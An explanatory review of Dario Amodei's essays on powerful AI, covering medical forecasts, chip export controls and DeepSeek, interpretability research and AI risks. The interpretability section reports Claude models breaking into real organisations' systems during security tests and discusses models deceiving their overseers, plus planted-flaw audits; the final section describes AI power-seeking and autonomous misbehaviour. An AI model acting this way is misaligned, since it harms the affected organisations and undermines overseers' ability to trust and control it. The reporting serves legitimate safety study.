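# Dario Amodei's essays on powerful AI, 2024 to 2026

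## "Machines of Loving Grace": what powerful AI could do, and when

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He began as a biologist and, according to his website, earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and then held a research post at Stanford's medical school. He moved into AI in 2014, worked at Google, and became vice president of research at OpenAI, where he led development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2021 he and several OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic.

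On his personal website Amodei collects essays, shorter posts, research papers, op-eds and interviews. Seven pieces carry the main line of his thinking about AI:

- *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024, on what AI could do for human welfare.
- *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025, on limiting sales of advanced chips to China.
- *The Urgency of Interpretability*, April 2025, on research that tries to read from a model's internal workings what it is computing and why.
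- *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026, on the dangers of powerful AI.
- *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026, on the laws he thinks the technology requires.
- *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026, on slowing the growth of AI capabilities.
- *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026, on principles for legislation to that end.

Some of the essays are very long. The January 2026 essay runs to 20,000 words, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. The later pieces take their central definition and much of their optimism from *Machines of Loving Grace*.

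Amodei wrote "Machines of Loving Grace" partly to correct the impression that he was a pessimist, which people had formed because he and Anthropic talk mostly about risk. The essay sketches a world in which everything goes right, so all its forecasts, which he calls guesses, depend on powerful AI arriving and on nothing going badly wrong afterwards.

### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the usual term, artificial general intelligence, which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction. He prefers "powerful AI" and gives it six properties:

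1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It has every interface available to a person who works remotely (text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet) and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them alone, asking for clarification where a smart employee would.
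4. It has no body, but it can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. Its developer can reuse the training hardware to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately or collaborate as people do.

Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The forecasts that follow depend on the vast size of this workforce as much as on its intelligence.

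### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejects two views of how fast such a workforce would change the world. The first is the singularity, in which intelligence builds on itself and solves everything within seconds or days. He objects that someone would still have to build the hardware and wait for the cells to grow. He does expect AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, for the same reason. The second view is that superhuman intelligence would add very little, because data or social habits already limit the pace of progress. His reply is more an intuition than an argument. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would speed up progress on, especially if they could act as well as analyse.

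Amodei borrows an idea from economics to work between the two extremes. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots do not help much. He applies the same reasoning to intelligence, using "marginal return to intelligence" to mean how much faster a task goes when you apply more intelligence and leave everything else unchanged. That return depends on what else the task needs.

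Amodei lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals don't grow faster when the experimenter is more intelligent. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are intrinsically complex, so even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three mutually attracting bodies only slightly further ahead than computers can now. People impose constraints through clinical trial laws, habits, and fears like those that held back nuclear power. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits.

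Most of these limits weaken with time. A clever enough workforce could build the accelerator faster, or devise cell experiments that replace animal ones. So Amodei expects intelligence to be heavily constrained at first and then to find ways around the limits. He can't work out from the framework how long that will take, so he has to estimate it field by field, and his critics dispute those estimates.

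*The Engineer as Magus*, published in Programmable Mutter, objects to measuring intelligence in units. It says Amodei "confuses artifice with intelligence" and imagines genius as a utility that can be turned on like a tap. If creativity does not come in interchangeable units, it makes little sense to ask what one more unit would achieve.

### The compressed 21st century

Amodei is most confident about biology. He describes powerful AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments and runs them, either through laboratory robots or by directing human staff as a professor directs graduate students. He grants that experiments are slow, that clean data is scarce, and that it is hard to alter one part of human metabolism without disturbing another. But he disagrees with the many biologists who conclude that AI will only ever be a better way to analyse data that others collect.

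Amodei argues that a very small number of discoveries, about one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as CRISPR gene editing, better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. With many more talented researchers, he argues, such discoveries would come at least ten times as often. At that rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

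The argument depends mostly on the tenfold figure, which Amodei supports with the history of these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than random search. Many came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Successful projects were often scrappy and did not have massive funding. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so a big enough workforce could pursue them in parallel. This history is decent evidence that good ideas in biology go unpursued, but much weaker evidence for a speedup of tenfold in particular.

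Amodei says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both are at least hundredfold rates, but the second leaves less time for unavoidable delays. Some discoveries need earlier ones, and experiments take a certain time however many run side by side, so a year is too short for the several rounds of trial and error that fit in a decade. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* thought even this too cautious, arguing that humanlike robots alone could speed up experiments by a factor of ten or more.

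People who work on drugs tend to attack a different premise, that everything else in medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries. A participant in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, who chose to work on machine learning close to the clinical stage, said that the field is very rarely short of interesting ideas but lacks a cheap way to test them. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* describes the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell's finding that the cost of discovering a new drug has risen about a hundredfold since 1950. The cost kept rising through the birth of biotechnology and the Human Genome Project, even though genome sequencing, which is on Amodei's own list of transformative tools, did transform biology.

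Suppose the big discoveries account for half of all progress, the bottom of Amodei's range, and the other half continues at its old pace. A tenfold rise in the rate of discoveries would then make overall progress 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5), so a decade would yield roughly 55 years of progress instead of 100. Reaching 100 would require testing and development to speed up as well.

Biologists also raise the problem of data. Martin Borch Jensen, founder of Gordian Biotechnology, says in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* that AI will hit a bottleneck wherever a question needs data that nobody can produce at scale. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a direct response to Amodei, treats faster experiments and better datasets as conditions for the compression. Amodei could accept both claims, since his list of limits includes data and the speed of the world. He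 and the biologists disagree about how much of the experimental work a virtual biologist could speed up through intelligence.

Clinical trials are the hardest case. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, and measuring such a small benefit takes a huge study. A drug that works very well can be tested on fewer patients and qualifies for faster approval. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. He assumes a good drug would take about a year from start to finish, which leaves time for several attempts within the decade.

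Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* rejects that premise. However sure researchers are that a drug works, they must still show a benefit on an endpoint, which is either the outcome that matters to patients or an accepted substitute for it. Near-certainty is also a long way off, because today's models learn mainly from cells and animals, and only more early trials in humans would supply the data they lack.

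Amodei has since moved some way towards his critics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that drugs usually take 7 to 8 years to get through the American and European regulators, and warned that AI would overload the system unless governments reformed it. He wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and for surrogate endpoints in ageing and brain disease. A ten-year window allows about ten successive rounds of learning from patients if each drug takes a year, but only one if each takes 7 or 8 years.

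Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and Amodei infers that human science alone would eliminate most cancer this century. That is roughly right, since a 2% annual decline would leave 13% of today's death rate after 100 years (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). But he also thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible, in new cases as well as deaths. At 2% a year, a 95% fall in the death rate would take about 148 years (ln 0.05 / ln 0.98), about one and a half times the century he proposes to compress. To fall that far in ten years, the death rate would have to drop by 26% every year.

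The other forecasts on the list are at least as ambitious. Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's and most genetic disease, and double the human lifespan to 150. The lifespan forecast is the boldest, and his support for it is weak. He extends the twentieth-century trend, in which life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75, though he notes that the gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, which is a different problem from slowing ageing.

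### Minds, poor countries and work

Amodei applies his argument about biology to mental health too. He expects progress from new drugs and genetics, finer tools for recording and stimulating neurons, theory borrowed from the study of artificial neural networks, and behavioural help such as an AI coach. He guesses that together these could cure or prevent most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, in 5 to 10 years. Conditions that reflect the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, would be harder to treat. He worked in neuroscience, but says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease.

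Amodei is less sure about poor countries, because human constraints and corruption can hold back an economy even when it has the know-how. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" for their economies is growth of 20% a year, with 10 points from better economic decisions and 10 from the spread of new technology. The first 10 points are based on the East Asian economies that grew at about that rate. The scenario assumes that poor economies lack good decisions. Amodei says the economist Tyler Cowen has seriously raised the opposite worry, that social factors set the pace and extra intelligence adds little, though he doubts that Cowen fully believes it. The worry applies more to economic growth than to biology, because a finance minister who knows the right policy must still get a government to adopt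 it.

Amodei's arithmetic is also optimistic. He writes that 20% annual growth would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from about $2,000 to China's level in 5 to 10 years. Ten years of that growth gives about $12,400, close to China's figure of around $13,000, but five years gives only $5,000. Allowing for population growth of about 2.5% a year would bring the ten-year figure below $10,000.

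Amodei thinks people will find meaning without being the best at anything, as most already do, because it comes mainly from relationships and from effort at difficult things. He worries more about income. He argues that while AI does 90% of a job, workers become more productive by doing the remaining 10%, and that people may keep a place in the economy for some time even after AI surpasses them. Eventually, he expects, AI will become too cheap and too broadly capable for this to continue. He offers universal basic income as a small part of an answer and admits that nobody has a good one. By January 2026 he was forecasting large job losses within 1 to 5 years.

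### When powerful AI arrives

All of these forecasts start from the arrival of powerful AI, so their calendar dates depend on when it arrives. Amodei has discussed that timing repeatedly.

| Essay | Published | Arrival of powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | October 2024 | Could come "as early as 2026", or take much longer |
| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | January 2025 | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
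| *The Urgency of Interpretability* | April 2025 | Possibly as soon as 2026 or 2027 |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | January 2026 | A decent chance in 1–2 years, a very strong chance in the next few; a thought experiment set in about 2027 |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* | June 2026 | Likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two |

Amodei expects powerful AI soon mainly because of the scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected. His earliest date for powerful AI was one to two years away in October 2024 and still one to two years away in June 2026, so it has slipped to 2027 or 2028. 2026 was always the early end of a wide range, though, and his wording has grown more confident, from "could" to "likely".

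Amodei's date for the medical benefits has not slipped along with his date for powerful AI. In 2024 he wrote that an aggressive timeline would put the medical advances 7 to 12 years away, in 2031 to 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which is the same period. Either he now expects powerful AI to speed up medical progress more than he did in 2024, or he thinks the period of faster progress has already started.

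AI has met Amodei's definition of powerful AI on unsolved theorems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how well computers can approximate hard problems, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). These results are also evidence against the idea that AI can only imitate creative work, since a mathematician who had spent years on that conjecture said the proof contains a completely new construction. But Amodei's definition requires most fields, and a computer can't check a novel or a drug the way it can check a proof.

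The Navier–Stokes work is also relevant to the "country" part of the definition, because about 10,000 AI agents collaborated to find the solution in 88 hours. No mathematics department could match that scale, though it is well short of the millions of copies in the definition.

Whether AI can complete long tasks independently is harder to judge. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 Amodei cited a METR figure of about four hours for Anthropic's best model. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would reach a 40-hour week in about two months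 and a full working month in less than ten. However, the tasks are largely software, and a model that fails half the time is too unreliable for much unsupervised work.

The claim of superhuman skill with every interface looks weaker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. Even so, it shows a weakness in basic skills that remote work at a screen requires.

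None of this evidence bears on the operation of laboratory equipment, the property on which the compressed 21st century leans hardest.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it happens this century. This milestone sets a lower bar in each occupation than Amodei's Nobel Prize standard, but it covers every occupation, while his covers only most fields, so a single profession where AI lags could delay it for years. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs. These differences could explain part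 of the twenty-year gap, but hardly all of it.

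## Chips, China and the lead of democracies: the entente strategy and the DeepSeek essay

The governance chapter of *Machines of Loving Grace* is less hopeful than the chapters on medicine. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace as he expects it to favour health. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and it makes the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats depend on more effective. He therefore concludes that democracies will have to influence the outcome themselves.

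He calls his plan for doing so the entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its rivals. The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival.

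The plan assumes that the coalition would use its superiority well. A writer in Current Affairs calls this a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations", since the coalition's strongest member would be the United States, which had just invaded another country. Amodei concedes part of the point in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he says democratic governments might also misuse powerful AI.

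### Can anyone win the race?

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy would fail on its own terms. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he calls the competition to build human-level AI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes, because researchers are closer to building such a system than to controlling it. He expects that if the West scales quickly, China will too, both will cut corners on safety, and whoever finishes first will lose control of the result.

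Tegmark proposes that each country adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI they could show to be controllable, and human-level AI would be delayed until someone could show that it met this standard. Commenters replied that the proposal amounts to "build AI safely" without explaining how, and that people could use a controllable tool to build an uncontrollable one.

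In one exchange under the post, the disagreement comes down to how likely humans are to keep control of AI. The risk of lasting authoritarian rule is that probability multiplied by the chance that authoritarians prevail if humans keep control. Suppose the chance that authoritarians prevail is 50%. Someone who thinks humans are 90% likely to keep control would put the risk of authoritarian rule at 45% and the risk of losing control at 10%, so beating China looks like the main task. Someone who thinks humans are 20% likely to keep control would put the risk of authoritarian rule at 10% and the risk of losing control at 80%, so it hardly matters who wins.

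Amodei argues that a lead allows time for safety work. He told Axios in early 2026 that cutting off China's chip supply "gives us the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly", as Finviz reported. This answers Tegmark's objection only if the leader uses that time to make AI safer. The 2024 plan was to scale quickly, and Amodei did not call for a slowdown until September 2026.

### What DeepSeek did, and what it cost

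In early January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, called for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), an op-ed in the Wall Street Journal. Within weeks the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have made such controls pointless. In December it had released V3, a model trained mainly on internet text. In January it released R1, which it made by further training V3 to reason through problems step by step. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. If a nearly state-of-the-art model cost so little, AI companies might need far fewer chips, and withholding chips from China might achieve little.

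Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that the result was roughly what anyone in the field should have expected. He based this on three trends:

- The scaling laws link spending to ability. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.
- Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the price of each level. An advance that doubles efficiency brings the 40% model down to $5 million. His team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone cut costs 1.68-fold a year, and he guesses that the total by 2025 was about fourfold.
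- Now and then researchers find a new kind of training to scale. R1's reasoning stage was one. Companies had spent so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a short time several of them could make similar models.

To test V3 against the trend in training costs, Amodei compares it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should cost about 3 to 4 times less to train after that interval. He also judges that V3 was weaker than Sonnet, and that this difference was worth about another factor of two in training cost. Taking the top of the range, V3 could therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet and still have been on trend.

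Amodei says only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, V3 was five times cheaper. That is within the eightfold difference he allows for but more than the passage of time explains, so his conclusion depends on V3 having been weaker by a factor of two. Elsewhere in the essay he compares V3 to American models 7 to 10 months older. Over that interval, the trend explains an even smaller cut, of 2.2 to 3.2 times (4^(7/12) to 4^(10/12)). Outsiders can't check Sonnet's exact cost or the internal tests behind his judgement of quality. Still, his argument easily refutes the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

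The $6 million also covers only the training of one model. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that Bank of America called the figure misleading because it left out research, experiments and data. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He guesses that a major American AI company had two to three times as many.

Amodei may have underrated R1, which he considered much less innovative than V3. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls* pointed to R1-Zero, a variant that learned to reason without first being trained on worked examples. The team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. But Amodei's case for export controls rests on the supply of chips, not on DeepSeek's originality.

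### Why cheaper training makes chips matter more

Amodei's argument for the controls has four premises:

1. Companies put any savings from cheaper training into stronger models, so spending keeps rising. American and Chinese labs will both use DeepSeek's efficiency tricks in models that cost billions.
2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.
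3. Several American companies will have that many chips. China cannot make comparable ones any time soon, so it would have to get them from abroad.
4. Only well-enforced export controls can stop it from doing so.

If all four are true, the controls determine whether one power or two will have powerful AI. If both the United States and China have it, Amodei expects that China could pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If only the United States and its allies have it, they might use it to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He says the aim is to deny China military dominance, not to keep it from sharing in the medical and scientific benefits.

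The step from a lead in AI to military superiority is the least supported part of the argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a better model alone does not produce drones, which also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units. Amodei's own remark about Chinese industry supports this objection. If China would win at equal levels of AI, democracies need some lead just to match it, and he never says how large a lead would give them superiority.

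### Self-reliance, leaks and self-interest

Chip makers argue that restrictions push China to build its own industry, eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) reported. Some evidence supports this. According to Brussels Report, Reuters found in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the equipment needed to make the most advanced chips. Months earlier, the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes such machines, had said China would need "many, many years".

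A prototype is still far from mass production, and in their op-ed Amodei and Pottinger doubted that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could meet even domestic demand. How much this objection matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. If Amodei is right that it is a year or two away, the controls have to work only until then, but if it arrives in the 2040s, China will have had decades to build the chip industry that the controls encouraged.

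DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described chips as a constraint. A written answer in a congressional hearing record (U.S. Congress, 2025) cites his statement that Chinese labs need up to four times as much computing power to match American results.

Smuggling is a less serious problem for Amodei's argument. He accepts that some of DeepSeek's chips were probably smuggled, but says the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands. At the price he gives for DeepSeek's chips, about $20,000 each, a million would cost $20 billion, and he thinks even $10 billion of trade is hard to hide. However, the essay does not consider that a Chinese company could rent chips in a foreign data centre without smuggling any.

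Anthropic also stands to gain if its Chinese competitors run short of chips. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarised the essay as presenting a choice between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. Some Chinese engineers have a similar view. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wants the best AI to be open and cheap and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it that way.

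The chip makers who oppose the controls also have a commercial interest, so motive alone doesn't show which side is right. Most of Amodei's premises can be judged without trusting him, but his interest matters most where the argument uses figures that only Anthropic has, such as the cost of Sonnet.

### The record to late 2026

Washington never applied the controls as strictly as Amodei wanted. In 2025 he asked for a ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell to China. That December the Trump administration approved sales of the more powerful H200, a decision Chris McGuire called a "sea change" in policy at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing. The US government was to take a 25% cut, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview for Bloomberg's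 *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month as the interview, he called blocking chips and chip-making tools perhaps the most important single action available.

Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. In January 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek 7 to 10 months behind the American leaders. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described it as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American ones.

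That gap is smaller than the difference in chips would suggest. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. If costs fall fourfold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 20 months to reach the leader's present level (ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years), or less if its own supply grew. National totals are only a rough guide to what one lab can use. Even so, either chips matter less than Amodei's second premise implies, or Chinese labs have found ways around the shortage, perhaps by renting chips in data centres abroad.

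### Controls and talks together

By June 2026, Amodei was listing export controls among measures that "are not enough". In his September essay, he put the American lead to a new use, arguing that companies in democracies can slow down, but only by as much as they are ahead of projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, he expects China to take the lead and then either take the safety risks that American companies had avoided or dominate democracies militarily.

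In the same essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but a lead of only some months would not give researchers that much time. To get the rest, the United States must either widen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well, and Amodei wants it to try both. He asked Washington to withhold chips and chip-making equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, and he made coordination with authoritarian governments the last step of his plan for pacing AI.

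Beijing's first response was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to slow it down. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". Bauschard raises a worse possibility, that an overwhelming American lead could convince China that its time to act was running out and prompt it to move first against Taiwan or the American AI effort.

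The controls leave room for some cooperation. In November Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, while repeating that the United States should keep its controls on chips. But slowing down, unlike reporting incidents, would require the two countries to give up some capability. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They think the United States will have to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual slowdown.

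## The dangers of powerful AI: "The Urgency of Interpretability" and "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei hopes that a lead over China will allow more time for safety research, above all for interpretability. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, argues that AI companies must learn to tell what their models are doing internally before those models become overwhelmingly powerful.

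An ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote, but nobody writes a language model's behaviour that way. Developers choose a structure, a body of data and a training method, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs are good. The developers can see all these numbers, but the numbers have no labels, and nothing in training arranges them so that people can follow them. An engineer can therefore trace the whole calculation that produced a word without learning why the model produced that word.

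### Features and circuits

A language model consists of artificial neurons, simple units that each pass on a number. In the 2010s, researchers found that some neurons in image models responded to one recognisable thing, such as a car or a wheel. Most neurons in language models respond to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas, because a model learns more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

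Anthropic and others used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find features, which are combinations of neurons that each match a single concept. Researchers can also strengthen a feature. When Anthropic did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The company found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, which would mean Anthropic had mapped at most about 3% of them.

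A circuit is a group of features that activate one another in sequence. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and the "Texas" and "capital" features together activate an "Austin" feature. By April 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected each model to contain millions.

Amodei wants interpretability tools mainly because a model's behaviour is poor evidence of its honesty. A deceptive model could answer every question as an honest one would, while its internal activity revealed the deception. He therefore advises companies not to train models on what the tools reveal, since the tools would then no longer work as an independent check. In an early trial, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools.

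### A race between interpretability and capability

Amodei bet strongly that this research would produce a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he described the field as being in a race with the models. Anthropic set a goal that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That is less than a full MRI, but the deadline is three years before the earliest date in his bet.

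To improve the odds, he asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and invited academics, especially neuroscientists, to join the field. He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, but not to mandate interpretability tests, because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. He also asked for chip controls, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years.

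Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, shares the enthusiasm for the research but doubts the target. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that any current method can check a superintelligent system with high reliability. He thinks advocates of interpretability apply a double standard, because they see that a clever model could fake its answers but overlook how error-prone the tools for reading its internals are. To prove that a model contains no circuit for deception, researchers would have to know they hadn't missed one. A commenter under Nanda's post estimated that the best explanations so far account for only 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they cover. Nanda would keep interpretability as one layer of defence among several. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda now considers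 the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objects to the whole approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare it to forecasting the weather by following every molecule. They argue that because a large model takes up terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also point to the field's record, including Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to scale back its work on sparse autoencoders after the technique did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They would rather study patterns of activity across the whole network, as Hendrycks does in his own research.

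Their argument about length is a strong objection to the goal of explaining a model completely, but Amodei doesn't need a complete explanation. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without being able to explain how the brain works. Interpretability's track record is a more serious problem for him, and the latest evidence adds to it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a study of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. One of the models had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the researchers wanted to know whether its internal activity matched. This is the kind of question interpretability is supposed to answer. They used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into English text, and the results "weakly" suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent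 with it. The researchers warned that the tool can make things up, and put more trust in what the model had written and in its answers to follow-up questions. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. With 2027 weeks away, the company can't yet reliably detect a serious problem even when it knows which transcript to examine.

### Fifty million geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei moved from a single remedy to the whole range of dangers. He asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and that they can take ten mental steps for every one that anyone else takes. A national security adviser would have five things to worry about:

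- Autonomous misbehaviour. The newcomers might have aims of their own. They would not need bodies to pursue them, because they could take over robots and vehicles, or pay and manipulate people.
- Misuse for destruction. If they work for whoever hires them, terrorists can hire them too.
- Misuse for seizing power. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Armed drones and automated surveillance would remove that limit. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but his list also includes democratic governments and AI companies.
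- Economic disruption. Even peaceful geniuses could put most people out of work and concentrate wealth. Ordinary citizens have political influence partly because the economy needs them, and they could lose it.
- Indirect effects. A century of science in a decade would bring changes faster than societies could absorb them, such as altered human biology, or people who let an AI direct everything they do and say.

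Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this picture is too static. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects that such a population would immediately start building better AI, so he thinks it is mostly the wrong question to ask how the world would live with it for several years. Amodei mentions that AI could soon build its successors without human help, but his five risks mostly concern geniuses whose abilities don't improve.

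### Misalignment as a risk, not a certainty

Amodei places himself between two views of whether AI would turn against people. One is that it can't happen, because developers train models to do as they are told, and a model has no more source of rebellious impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner. Amodei understands this to be the position of Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer. The other view is that disaster is inevitable, because power helps with almost any goal, so a model that learns to achieve many goals will also learn to seek power and will eventually take it from humans.

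Amodei thinks the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power is plausible but unproven. In his account, language models first learn many humanlike personas from vast amounts of human writing. Later training mostly selects among these personas, and it can teach a model how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve. Such a model does not have to work out its methods from its goals alone, so it will not necessarily seek power.

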